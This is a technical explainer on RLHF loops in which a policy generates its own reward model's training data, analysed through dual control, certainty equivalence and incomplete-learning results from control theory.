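# Learning a reward model from data generated by the policy it trains

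## How does a policy come to generate its own reward model's training data?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's judgments of its output. Developers mostly use it on large language models that have already learned to predict text, to make their answers more helpful and easier to steer. People can often recognise a good answer without being able to write a formula for one, so annotators compare answers. A second model, the reward model, learns from their choices to give each answer a score, and the first model then trains to raise that score.

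Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used the method on simulated robots and Atari games. Three processes ran at the same time. The policy acted and learned to earn more predicted reward, raters watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of its behavior and chose the better clip in each pair, and a separate reward model learned to predict reward from all the comparisons so far. The raters' choices therefore shaped what the policy tried next, which in turn supplied new clips for them to compare.

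Engineers knew about loops of this kind long before language models. Adaptive control, which tunes a controller while the controller is running a system whose properties are uncertain, emerged in the 1960s from practical needs in aerospace, manufacturing and process control (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026, *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*). Its findings on estimating and acting at the same time bear on whether RLHF learns the right reward.

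### One turn of the loop

The policy is the model being trained, written π(y | x), the probability of response y to prompt x. Given a prompt that asks for an explanation of compound interest for a ten-year-old, the policy generates two responses, which differ because generation is random. An annotator marks one as better. The developer stores the prompt, both responses and the label, fits the reward model to the stored comparisons, and adjusts the policy to make responses that the reward model scores highly more likely. A penalty keeps the policy close to a fixed reference policy, usually the model as it was after supervised fine-tuning on example answers. The adjusted policy then generates the responses to the next prompt.

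Turning choices into scores takes an assumption about how the two relate. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, in which the chance of preferring one response depends only on the difference between the two true rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r\*(x, y₁) − r\*(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r\* is the true reward, which nobody observes. When two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A difference of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance, and a difference of 3 gives it 95%. Christiano and colleagues compared the scale to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts each player's chance of winning.

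Fitting the reward model then means choosing the scores r that make the recorded choices most probable. With y⁺ for the preferred response and y⁻ for the other, the developer minimises the negative log-likelihood

ℓ(r) = − Σ log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)),

summed over the stored comparisons. Only responses that somebody has compared appear in this sum. For any other response, the score depends on how the reward model happens to generalise.

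The sum also contains only differences between scores, so adding the same constant to the score of every response to a prompt does not change ℓ. As Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, the comparisons can therefore determine the reward only up to a shift for each prompt. This ambiguity does not harm the policy.

To see why, look at what the policy update tries to maximise, the KL-regularised objective:

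J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − (1/η) E[KL(π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x))]

The first term is the expected score. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy: it is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the policy's own responses, and it is zero only when the two agree. A larger η means a weaker penalty and stronger optimisation. (Notation varies. Chen and colleagues write the penalty as β = 1/η, and some papers use η for the penalty itself.)

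This problem has an exact solution. Define

π_r(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(η r(x, y)) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. For each prompt a little algebra turns the objective into (1/η)[log Z(x) − KL(π ‖ π_r)]. The first part does not depend on π, and the second is best when the divergence is zero, so the optimal policy is π_r itself: the reference policy, reweighted by the exponential of the reward. A shift in all the scores for a prompt multiplies the numerator and Z(x) by the same factor and cancels.

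Suppose the reference policy gives response A 90% of the time and response B 10%, and B scores one point higher. The optimal policy gives B about 23% of the time with η = 1 and about 94% with η = 5. If the reward model gives B an extra point by mistake, B's odds against A still rise by a factor of e^η, which is about 148 at η = 5. Developers cannot compute Z(x) in practice because it is a sum over every possible response, so they approximate the optimal policy with reinforcement learning algorithms such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

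### Fixed, iterated and online data

Nothing described so far requires the reward model to learn from data generated by the policy it trains. In offline RLHF, the simplest arrangement, the developer collects comparisons once, fits the reward model once and optimises the policy against it. The comparison data stay fixed as the policy changes.

In offline training, the reward model does not learn from the responses that the policy generates during training, even if it scores them. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for training an open language model, uses a ready-made open reward model to score these responses. Nobody compares the responses, so they provide no new labels for training the reward model. The developers found that one set of prompts, with broad and complex instructions, was hard for the reward model to evaluate consistently. Because the reward model was fixed, training had no step in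 which new labels could correct this problem.

In iterated RLHF, the policy generates the responses used to train its next reward model. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) gives the algorithm. In round k, the policy from round k − 1 generates two responses to each prompt. After the responses are labelled, the developer trains a new reward model on the comparisons and optimises the policy against it. The developer can train the reward model on only the newest comparisons, all comparisons so far, or a sample from each round. The policy can start each round from its previous version or from the supervised model.

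Companies run this loop on real products. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta took a social chat model through 15 versions between January 2024 and September 2025. Each deployed version supplied conversations for annotation, the annotations were used to update the reward models, and the reward models guided the training of the next version. The paper compares this process to climbing a hill of unknown shape by sampling around the current position, estimating the slope, taking a step and sampling again. Each step has to be large enough to make progress but small enough that the estimate still holds.

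Online RLHF, in the broad sense, covers any scheme that collects comparisons from the changing policy throughout training. Iterated RLHF does this in batches, while theorists often analyse a version with an update after every comparison. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) explains that practitioners prefer batches because updating a large language model is expensive. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, report that a round typically lasted about a week for Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama 2. They add that Llama 2's developers started with 1.5 million open-source comparisons and kept them in the mixture throughout, so even a closed loop may include a large amount of data that its policy did not generate.

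These terms vary in meaning across papers. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) introduced "iterated online RLHF" and noted that its use of "online" was unusual, because the researchers trained a new model in each iteration instead of continuing with the same one.

"Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" reports that its reward models became less well calibrated and less robust at higher scores, and attributes this to a lack of comparisons in that range. This problem is the main reason practice moved toward fresh data. The reward model learns from the starting model's responses, but optimisation shifts the policy toward high-scoring responses that the starting model rarely gives, so the scores that now matter most rest on the fewest labels. To fill in the upper end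 of the range, the researchers used their best policy to generate the next pairs.

Pairs of responses from newer policies are also harder to judge. The final reward model, trained on all the data, agreed with people on 74% of held-out comparisons from the earlier models, 70% of those from the same models with rejection sampling (generating several responses and keeping the ones that score best), and 67% of those from the online policies. The researchers took this as a sign that good responses are harder to tell apart than mediocre ones, which seems right. New labels therefore arrive where they are needed, but each one may be less informative.

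*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) later formalised this mismatch as a term in a bound on RLHF's error. Using comparisons closer to the policy's own distribution can shrink that term, though the analysis gives no rule for how many labels to collect. But once the policy generates the pairs, the data and the reward estimate depend on each other. *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment* (2026) criticises most existing pipelines for being heuristic and leaving this dependence largely unaddressed. Some theorists now model it explicitly as a bilevel problem, in which one optimisation is nested inside another.

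### Overoptimisation and regret

Fresh data are meant to prevent overoptimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while the true reward stalls or falls. Measuring overoptimisation with human annotators is expensive, because they would have to keep judging the policy at every stage. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, simulated the annotators instead. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to supply both the labels and the "gold" reward, which stood in for the true reward. They then trained smaller reward models on those labels and optimised policies against the smaller models.

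The gold reward first rose and then fell. For best-of-n sampling, in which the policy generates n responses and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one, the gold reward followed d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. This curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. For reinforcement learning, the gold reward followed d(α − β log d), which bends down more gently. Larger reward models and more comparisons improved the results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models learned almost nothing. The KL penalty stopped the policy earlier on the same curve without raising the curve, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

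How much optimisation can a given dataset support, then? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, give an answer for fixed data. In their model the rewards of possible responses are independent normal draws with standard deviation s, and each prompt makes a fraction p of all responses relevant. With M comparisons and a divergence of at most K, no policy can gain more over the starting policy than

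s √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The bound includes K because a policy close to its starting point cannot be very selective. It includes the logarithm because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best of that many normal draws exceeds the average by only a limited amount. The smaller of the two sets the limit. In experiments with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, the square-root-of-logarithm form fitted closely, with R² between 97% and 99%.

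The divergence budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as many labels justify only about 2.3 more units of divergence. But the proof assumes that whoever picks the pairs has no information about the rewards. Iterated and online RLHF deliberately break that assumption, since the policy that generates the pairs has already learned from earlier labels. The bound therefore gives a baseline for these methods without showing whether they beat it.

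For a learner that acts while it learns, theorists usually keep score with regret, the total shortfall against the best policy over T rounds:

Regret = Σ [J\*(r\*) − J(r\*, π_t)],

where π_t is the policy in round t, J(r\*, π) is the objective under the true reward, and J\*(r\*) is its highest possible value. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average shortfall per round goes to zero. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline*, use regret for deployment, where users receive every response that the learner tries out. For training they use the shortfall of the final policy alone, because a bad response on the way costs little more than an annotator's time. Both measures use the true reward. Outside a simulation nobody can compute either one, and a rising score from the reward model is no substitute.

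### The same loop in the vocabulary of control

Vernade and colleagues treat "policy" and "controller" as synonyms. The other rows of the table below are analogies. Theoretical work on RLHF mostly describes the same objects in terms of bandits, which are problems of repeated choice among options with unknown payoffs.

| Control | RLHF |
|---|---|
| Unknown parameter | True reward |
| Input | Pair of responses to a prompt |
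| Measurement | Preference label |
| Estimator | Reward model |
| Controller | Policy |

The analogy is imperfect in several ways, beginning with the measurement. A sensor on a machine typically returns a number with some noise, while an annotator returns one of two labels, which carries at most one bit. How informative that label is depends on the pair. If the two responses are nearly identical, the label is close to random and there is little difference for it to reveal. If one is far better, the label is almost certain in advance and shows little about how large the gap is. The slope of the logistic function, which determines how sensitive the label is to the size of the gap, falls from 0.25 at a reward difference of 0 to below 0.007 at a difference of 5.

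Li and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of a response, with unknown weights. The label then depends only on the difference between the two responses' features, so that difference is the input to the system. To learn a feature's weight, the controller has to generate pairs that differ in that feature.

A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the word fragments from which it builds text, can produce about 10⁴⁷⁰ different responses of 100 tokens. Any dataset covers only a tiny fraction of these, so the reward model's scores for the rest depend on how it generalises from that fraction.

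The largest gap concerns dynamics. In an ordinary control problem the system has a state, such as the position and speed of an aircraft, and each action changes the state in which the next action takes place. Xiong and colleagues model RLHF as a contextual bandit, where prompts come from a fixed distribution and answering one has no effect on the next. The "plant", as engineers call the thing under control, just sits there. The closest control problem is therefore a static one: find the best setting of an unknown, unchanging function from noisy measurements. Much of control theory is about keeping a moving system stable, and that part has little to say about such a plant. (The simulated robots of 2017 did have dynamics, and long conversations arguably bring some back.)

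The learner changes during training. The comparisons collected so far determine the reward estimate, which determines the policy, which in turn determines the comparisons collected next. Plain RLHF optimises the policy against the current reward model as if it were the true reward. Control engineers call this certainty equivalence, and *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015) contrasts it with dual control, which also takes into account what the controller will learn from an action.

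The data this loop produces may not identify the true reward. The Anthropic researchers worried that RLHF makes a policy's output, and therefore the comparisons, less varied, so they deployed several snapshots of the policy at once. Whether the reward model's errors get corrected may also depend on their direction. If the reward model overrates a response, the policy gives that response often, and annotators get many chances to vote it down. If the reward model underrates a response by a single point, the policy's odds of giving it fall by a factor of 148 at η = 5, and the comparison that would expose the error may never be made.

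## What does dual control say about acting and learning at once?

A certainty-equivalent controller chooses each input for its immediate benefit and learns only as a by-product. *Dual control theory. I* (Feldbaum, 1960) introduced and named dual control, in which the controller's inputs serve both to control the plant and to learn about it. Two months later, *Dual control theory. II* (Feldbaum, 1960) gave the optimal algorithm in general form. In *On a class of dual control learning systems* (1964), Feldbaum described dual control as combining "trial actions of a cognitive nature" with directive actions that bring the plant to the required state.

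Dual control minimizes a single loss, added up over time. Information counts only to the extent that it lowers later losses, so the problem itself determines how much performance a piece of information is worth.

To compute that sum, the controller's state has to include its belief, the probability distribution over the unknown parameter given all inputs and measurements so far. Each measurement updates this belief even though the parameter is fixed, and the input affects how much the belief is likely to change. So the controller has a changing state to influence even when the plant never changes, as with the fixed true reward in the usual model of RLHF.

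Write b for the belief, u for the input, g(b, u) for the expected present cost, and b′ for the belief after the next measurement. The lowest expected cost from period t onward then satisfies the Bellman equation:

J_t(b) = min over u of { g(b, u) + E[J_{t+1}(b′)] }

The expectation averages over every measurement that might follow u, weighting each by its probability under the current belief. Solving the equation starts at the last period, where no later decision can use new information, and works backwards.

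### A two-period example

Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson (2026), in *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, study what may be the smallest model in which acting and learning interact:

y = θu + e

Here θ is an unknown number, u is the input, y is the measurement and e is normally distributed noise with variance 1. The belief about θ is a normal distribution with mean m and variance P, so m and P describe it completely.

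Bayes' rule multiplies the prior density, proportional to exp(−(θ − m)²/2P), by the likelihood of the measurement, proportional to exp(−(y − θu)²/2). The product is again the exponential of a quadratic in θ, so the new belief is also normal. The coefficient of −θ²/2 in the exponent is 1/P + u², and for a normal distribution that coefficient is one over the variance. Hence

1/P′ = 1/P + u², or P′ = P/(1 + Pu²).

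The mean moves to m′ = m + [Pu/(1 + Pu²)](y − um). The formula for P′ does not contain y, so the controller can calculate before taking the measurement how much variance an input will remove. A zero input removes none, because y is then pure noise.

Now suppose there are two periods, each with loss (u − θ)², so the best input is θ. The controller observes only y, never the loss, much as RLHF uses labels rather than the true reward. If the current belief about θ has mean m and variance P, the expected loss in a period is (u − m)² + P. The prior has m = 0 and P = 4.

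In the second period there is nothing left to learn for, so the controller plays u = m′ and expects to lose P′. The expected total for a first input u is therefore

u² + 4 + 4/(1 + 4u²).

Certainty equivalence sets u = 0, the best input for the first period alone. This input yields no information, so the variance stays at 4 and the expected total cost is 8. The dual input instead minimizes the expected total cost over both periods. With s = u², the derivative of that cost with respect to s is 1 − 16/(1 + 4s)², which is zero at s = 0.75. The dual input is therefore u = ±√0.75, or about ±0.87. It cuts the variance from 4 to 1, and the expected total cost is 0.75 + 4 + 1 = 5.75.

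| First input | Expected loss, period 1 | Expected loss, period 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 4.25 | 2 | 6.25 |
| 0.87 | 4.75 | 1 | 5.75 |
| 1.5 | 6.25 | 0.4 | 6.65 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.24 | 8.24 |

In the last row, an input of 2 gives very accurate knowledge of θ but still does worse than not probing at all. Only the size of the input matters here, not its sign.

For a general P, the same calculation gives s = (P − 1)/P, which is positive only if P exceeds 1. The saving over certainty equivalence is then (P − 1)²/P. If P is 1 or less, the best first input is zero, and the optimal controller leaves the uncertainty about θ unchanged because reducing it would lose more than it gains.

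That threshold depends on the horizon. If the controller had to use the second-period estimate N times without learning anything more, probing would be worthwhile whenever P exceeded 1/√N, which is 0.1 for N = 100. *Sharp Critical Minimax Laws and No-Learning Thresholds in Continuous-Time Adaptive Control* (2026) derives an exact boundary for experimentation in a continuous-time problem with a finite horizon.

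The threshold also depends on the prior mean being zero. For any other mean m, the certainty-equivalent input is m. Moving the input slightly further from zero adds a loss proportional to the square of the move, while the variance falls in proportion to the move. A little extra probing is therefore always worthwhile, though the gain may be tiny.

### Caution and the turn-off phenomenon

In the example, uncertainty adds the same P to the expected loss whatever the input, so it gives no reason to act less strongly. Many problems do give such a reason. Suppose that θ is the gain of a machine, the effect on the output of one unit of input, and that the output y should hit a target w. The expected squared miss is

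(mu − w)² + Pu² + 1.

The middle term grows with the input, because a large push through an uncertain gain has an uncertain result. A certainty-equivalent controller ignores that term and sets u = w/m. A cautious controller minimises the whole expression, which multiplies the certainty-equivalent input by m²/(m² + P). With m = 1, w = 1 and P = 4, the certainty-equivalent input is 1 and the cautious input is 0.2. Ritschel (2025) gives the general form of the cautious rule in *Stochastic Adaptive Control*, from lectures at the Technical University of Denmark. A dual controller considers both the same present cost and the effect of the input on later beliefs, which pushes the input back up. With one period left, it chooses the same input as the cautious controller.

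The KL penalty in RLHF resembles caution in that it holds the policy back. However, the developer usually sets its strength, and that strength does not change with how uncertain the reward model is about a particular response.

Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, separated the two motives by approximating the future cost and splitting the total into a deterministic part, a caution term and a probing term. They then simulated a two-period problem in which a constant drift pushes the state away from its target and the controller does not know the gain of its input. To find the best first input, they simulated each candidate 10,000 times.

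In five of their seven cases, the best first input was smaller than the certainty-equivalent one, so caution outweighed probing. In one of these, the certainty-equivalent input was 5.30, with an average cost of 17.18, while the best input was 2.46, with a cost of 12.50. The case closest to the two-period example above had a prior mean of zero for the gain. The certainty-equivalent input was then 0, since an input would have no effect on average, and the cost was 24.10. The best input was 1.67, which lowered the cost to 17.60.

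The same simulations are a reason not to expect too much from approximate dual control. Bar-Shalom and Tse's own algorithm did far better than certainty equivalence in the zero-mean case, but in another case its loss was 0.681, compared with 0.656 for certainty equivalence and an optimum of 0.605. They found that no approximate method was best overall, and the more sophisticated ones sometimes did worse than simpler ones.

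Caution also slows learning. In the numerical example above, the certainty-equivalent input of 1 reduces the variance from 4 to 0.8, while the cautious input of 0.2 reduces it only to about 3.4. High uncertainty makes the input small, and a small input produces little information, so the uncertainty stays high. Engineers call this the turn-off phenomenon, the subject of an early report from Lund, *On the Turn Off Phenomenon in Adaptive Control* (Wittenmark, 1971).

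If the gain is constant, the variance never rises and learning only slows down. (Whether the estimate can settle on a wrong value is a separate problem.) A drifting gain is worse because the variance can keep growing. One measurement removes P²u²/(1 + Pu²) of variance, and under the cautious rule this is always less than m²w², however large P becomes. With m = 0.5 and w = 1, a measurement removes less than 0.25. If the drift adds 0.3 in every period, then while m stays near 0.5 the variance keeps growing and the input keeps shrinking, so the controller gradually turns itself off. According to Ritschel's lecture, turn-off usually occurs when the gain or the control signal is small, which fits this bound. The lecture concludes that cautious control suits constant or nearly constant parameters but not general time-varying systems.

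*Adaptive dual control* (2002) also describes engineers' usual remedies, which include setting a minimum size for the input, adding a perturbation, or adding a term to the loss for the quality of the estimates.

### When is certainty equivalence optimal?

Dual control has no advantage over the simple method in one well-known class of problems. When a linear system has known parameters, the cost function is quadratic, and the sensors are linear with normally distributed noise, the best controller estimates the state and acts on the estimate as if it were exact.

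This is because the input in such a system changes the state but not how accurately the state can be estimated. An input has a dual effect if it changes both the state and the uncertainty that remains after later measurements. The terminology goes back to Feldbaum, and *Dual effect, certainty equivalence, and separation in stochastic control* (Bar-Shalom and Tse, 1974) connected it to the difference between passive and active learning. A passively adaptive controller uses the measurements it has already received. An actively adaptive controller also accounts for future measurements, which it can do only if its inputs have a dual effect. By analogy, plain iterated RLHF is passively adaptive because it refits the reward model to each new batch of labels but does not choose responses according to how much their labels would improve the reward model.

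Sensor noise that depends on the state is enough to create a dual effect. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (Corva, 2026) compares two actions, one that leaves the expected state at 0 and one that moves it to 2. If the noise is constant, the next measurement is equally informative after either action. If the noise variance is 1 + x², where x is the state, the sensor is noisier away from 0, and staying yields about 0.55 nats of information while moving yields about 0.17 (one nat is about 1.44 bits). RLHF clearly has a dual effect, because each label gives information about the responses in its pair, and the policy generates those responses.

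Bar-Shalom and Tse's theorem covers linear systems with quadratic costs and possibly nonlinear sensors. It states that certainty equivalence is optimal for every choice of cost weights if and only if the control has no dual effect of second order, which means that past inputs do not affect the covariance of the estimation error. For almost fifty years, this condition served as an exact test for whether certainty equivalence is optimal across all cost weights.

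Derpich and Yüksel (2022), in *Dual Effect, Certainty Equivalence and Separation Revisited*, accept that certainty equivalence is optimal when there is no dual effect, but they found an error in Bar-Shalom and Tse's proof of the converse. The optimal input minimises the sum of a quadratic term, which the certainty-equivalent input minimises by construction, and a remainder made up of future error covariances. If certainty equivalence is optimal for every weight R on the size of the input, then either the remainder does not depend on the input, or the certainty-equivalent input always minimises the remainder too. Bar-Shalom and Tse dismissed the second possibility because the certainty-equivalent input changes with R while the remainder does not. But when the state estimate is zero, the certainty-equivalent input is zero for every R, so their argument fails.

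Derpich and Yüksel's counterexample uses this gap. The state starts out normally distributed around zero, and the sensor reports nothing in odd periods and only the sign of the state in even ones. The certainty-equivalent input in the first period is therefore zero. This input also keeps both signs equally likely, which makes the next reading as informative as possible. Doing nothing is thus best for both control and learning, so certainty equivalence is optimal even though the input affects later uncertainty. In the two-period example, doing nothing was also the best control for the first period, but it was the least informative choice. Derpich and Yüksel also show that a weaker condition than the absence of a dual effect is enough to guarantee that certainty equivalence is optimal in this class of problems.

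The classical condition requires that the present input not affect future uncertainty. It fails in the model y = θu + e, because the variance P′ depends on the input u. But a change in the variance matters only if it changes the expected future cost. In October 2026 Wang and colleagues therefore asked when the expected future cost does not depend on the present input. When it does not, a certainty-equivalent input that minimises the present cost also minimises the sum of the present and expected future costs.

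For this model they obtain an exact test. An input that lowers the variance by an amount v also makes the future mean uncertain, with variance v, since new data will move the estimate one way or the other. The two changes cancel for every belief exactly when the future cost J(m, P) satisfies

∂J/∂P = ½ ∂²J/∂m²,

which is the heat equation of physics with variance in the role of time. For suitably smooth functions, this amounts to saying that J is the average, over the current belief, of what the future would cost if θ were known. Information cannot reduce a cost of that kind, because the controller would pay it even with perfect knowledge.

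In their example, J = m² + λP, the left side of the equation is λ and the right side is 1, so certainty equivalence is optimal at λ = 1. At λ = 2 the best input is larger in magnitude than the certainty-equivalent one (unless m is zero). At λ = 0.5 it is smaller, because information now raises the expected future cost. This last case cannot arise if J is computed from optimal future control, because an optimal controller could ignore the information. It can arise when J is an approximation, so a poor approximation could make a controller avoid useful data.

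In the two-period example, J = P, so the left side is 1, the right side is 0, and information has value. Certainty equivalence is still optimal there when P is at most 1, which illustrates Wang and colleagues' point that their condition is sufficient but not necessary. The condition also covers only a single step of the Bellman equation with one unknown number, so showing that certainty equivalence is optimal over a whole horizon would require checking every step.

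### Randomising against the worst case

The Bayesian calculations above need a prior. Minimax control instead uses a set of possible parameters and seeks the controller that does best in the worst case. *On Minimax Optimal Dual Control for Fully Actuated Systems* (Rantzer, 2025) solves one such problem exactly. The state x moves to Ax + Bu + w, where u is the control input and w is a disturbance. A stretches the state by a known factor α, but the direction is unknown, as is whether the input pushes forwards or backwards. An adversary picks these unknowns and the disturbances to maximize the squared size of the state minus γ² times the squared size of the disturbance, summed over time. The controller can keep this total finite if and only if γ is at least α + √(1 + α²), as Vinnicombe conjectured in 2004 for the one-dimensional case.

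The optimal controller computes a score for how strongly past data support the best-fitting parameters. If the score reaches 2α²|x|², the controller uses certainty equivalence, which means it treats those parameters as true and cancels the motion they predict. Below that threshold, it randomises its input. The average input is the certainty-equivalent one scaled down in proportion to the score, but the mean squared input stays at α²|x|². In one dimension, the controller can do this by pushing at full strength in a randomly chosen direction. With no data, it chooses either direction with equal probability. With a score halfway to the threshold, it has a 75% chance of choosing the direction that seems right.

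A cautious controller in the same position would push gently, but Rantzer's controller pushes just as hard as before. Only the direction depends on the evidence, so the input stays informative and turn-off does not occur. The coin toss is useful here because any fixed direction could be the wrong one against an adversary. It had no purpose in the two-period example, where +0.87 and −0.87 were equally good and the controller could have picked either.

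Rantzer simulated systems with 10 and 100 dimensions, in which the controller had to make one system follow another. It succeeded after almost exactly as many time steps as the system had dimensions. After that, the estimate of A improved more slowly, because a system that stays on target produces less data.

*Minimax optimal dual control* (Rantzer, 2026) treats a different case, in which A is known, there is a single input, and the vector B describing that input's effect is unknown. It gives a guaranteed bound on the worst case, with the same two modes. In a simulation of an unstable system, the controller does nothing for the first three time steps because exploration is not worthwhile in that region. It then randomises its input for one step, learns B quickly, and no longer needs to randomise.

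Both results rest on strong assumptions, including exact measurements of the state, and neither concerns preference data. Language models also sample at random, but in standard RLHF the reference policy, the reward estimates and η determine how random the output is, regardless of how much evidence supports those estimates.

### What an exact solution would require for reward learning

Translated to RLHF, the belief b becomes a probability distribution over reward functions. An ordinary reward model does not supply one, since it gives each response a single score and no measure of doubt about that score. Given such a distribution, Bayes' rule with the Bradley–Terry model turns a label into a new belief:

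b′(r) ∝ b(r) σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)),

where x is now the prompt, y⁺ the preferred response and y⁻ the other. Suppose that there are only two candidate reward functions, equally likely at first. Under one, response B is 2 points better than response A, and under the other it is 2 points worse. A label in favour of B raises the first candidate's probability from 50% to 88%, and a second such label raises it to 98%.

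The exact dual policy would choose its pair of responses by considering both possible labels. For each label, it would compute the new belief, the best next pair under that belief, the labels that might follow, and so on to the end of training. Because poor responses do little harm during training, as Li and colleagues argued, nearly all the value of a comparison at that stage comes from its effect on later policies. This removes most of the conflict between acting and learning, but the exact policy would still require all of the planning.

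This planning is infeasible for a language model. Twenty binary labels have about a million possible sequences, and the plan must specify which pair of responses to label next after each partial sequence. There are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens, so each step has about 10⁹⁴⁰ pairs to choose from.

The belief is also hard to represent. In the scalar example it remained normal, so two numbers described it. With a logistic label it is no longer normal, and Derpich and Yüksel point out that exact updating in nonlinear problems typically involves an infinite-dimensional object. The belief can be approximated by a normal distribution over the weights of a reward that is linear in known features. With 4,096 features, this takes 4,096 means and about 8.4 million variances and covariances, all of which are part of the state in the Bellman equation.

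Control theorists cannot exactly solve even problems far smaller than RLHF. For y = θu + e, the backward recursion generally yields no closed-form solution beyond the last steps. Wang, Li and Hjalmarsson (2026), in *Dynamic Programming for A Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, extend the model to a vector of unknown parameters. To prove that their algorithms converge, they replace the normal noise with a simpler discrete version. *Optimistic Online LQR via Intrinsic Rewards* (2026) calls finding the optimal dual controller intractable in general. Wittenmark (1995), in *Adaptive Dual Control Methods*, had already described the optimal solution as fairly easy to characterise but demanding to compute. Practical methods in both control and RLHF therefore replace the expected future cost with something easier to compute, such as a bonus for uncertain responses.

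## When does acting on the current estimate stop the learning?

Leaving out the expected future cost takes the least computation, but it brings back certainty equivalence. In the two-period example, the controller lost one period's information this way. Over a long run it can lose much more, because the estimate may settle permanently on a wrong value if the inputs chosen using that value produce no data that would correct it. This is called incomplete learning, a name that goes back to the economist Michael Rothschild in 1974.

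### A wrong value that attracts the estimate

Keskin and Zeevi (2017), in *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control*, prove the main theorem for the model y = θu + e, the same one as in the two-period example. This time θ has no prior, and the noise has variance σ². After every period the decision maker fits θ by least squares,

θ̂ = Σ uy / Σ u²,

and plays u = ψ(θ̂), where ψ(θ) is the input that would be best if θ were known. The theorem asks little of ψ. It must be differentiable and always rise or always fall, with a slope whose size stays between two positive bounds. Such a function crosses zero exactly once, at a value ζ. An input of zero makes y pure noise, so Keskin and Zeevi call ζ the uninformative estimate. They prove that whenever the true θ differs from ζ, the estimates converge to ζ with positive probability.

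In their example, θ = 2.5, σ = 3, ψ(θ) = θ − 1 and the first input is 1, so the right input is 1.5 and ζ = 1. The estimate converged to 1 in 20% of their 2,000 simulated runs of 10,000 periods, and the same 20% were still stuck there after 30,000 periods.

Suppose the first noise term happens to be −1.4. Then y = 1.1, the estimate is 1.1, and the next input is only 0.1. Rearranging the least-squares formula shows what the next measurement can do:

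new θ̂ = θ̂ + u(y − θ̂u)/S, where S is the sum of all squared inputs so far.

On average, this moves the estimate toward 2.5 by u²(θ − θ̂)/S, which is 0.014. The noise moves it by about uσ/S, or 0.30, in either direction. Halving the input halves the noise term but quarters the correction, so the correction almost vanishes near ζ.

In this example, once S exceeds about 2, the noise tends to move the estimate toward 1 rather than away from it. The input equals the estimate's distance from 1, and if we ignore the tiny correction, each period multiplies that distance by 1 + e/S. The multiplier averages 1, but its long-run effect depends on its average logarithm, which is negative once S exceeds about 2. (An investment that gains 50% one year and loses 50% the next is down 25%, for the same reason.) At S = 3 the distance typically shrinks by about a fifth per period. At S = 30 it shrinks by about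 half a percent, so the pull toward 1 weakens as data accumulate.

In the long run, the estimate converges either to the true value θ or to ζ. It always equals θ + (Σ ue)/S. If S grows without limit, the noise averages out and the estimate converges to θ. If S stays finite, the inputs must shrink to zero, which requires the estimate to converge to ζ. A decision maker trapped at ζ keeps collecting measurements forever, but their total information is finite.

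Prior knowledge can remove the trap. If the decision maker knows that θ is at least 1.2 and keeps the estimate in that range, the input never falls below 0.2. Every period then adds at least 0.04 to S, and the estimate converges to the truth with probability one. Keskin and Zeevi extend both results to nonlinear responses that depend on θu through a known increasing function with slope bounded away from zero. In their nonlinear example, 30% of the runs got stuck. The extension assumes continuous noise, so it does not directly cover the yes-or-no labels of the Bradley–Terry model.

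With more unknowns, the uninformative input changes over time. If y = α + βu + e and both α and β are unknown, it is the average of all past inputs. In Keskin and Zeevi's simulation of this case, the inputs settled at many different values, although the correct one was 1.1.

Varying the inputs prevents incomplete learning, but it can persist when only the parameter changes. When Keskin and Zeevi let θ cycle slowly between 2.5 and 4.5, about 20% of runs still converged to 1. When θ followed a random walk, which kept bringing it back toward ζ, about 45% did. Certainty equivalence tracked θ reliably only when θ moved steadily away from ζ. With θ = 1 + √(8 log(t + 1)), more than 96% of runs tracked it, because a larger θ calls for larger inputs, which raise the signal relative to the noise. By analogy, a reward model that has stopped receiving useful comparisons would not start learning again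 just because annotators' tastes drift.

### Earlier versions of the trap

In 1976, Anderson and Taylor simulated repeated least squares in a control problem, and their results suggested that the estimates always converge to the true values. *Iterated least squares in multiperiod control* (Lai and Robbins, 1982) gave a counterexample. If the inputs are confined to a bounded interval, they can reach one end and stay there. A constant input is enough to estimate the average response to that input, but not to separate the response's intercept from its slope. Keskin and Zeevi later found incomplete learning in the interior too, with no limit on the inputs, so boundaries are not its only cause.

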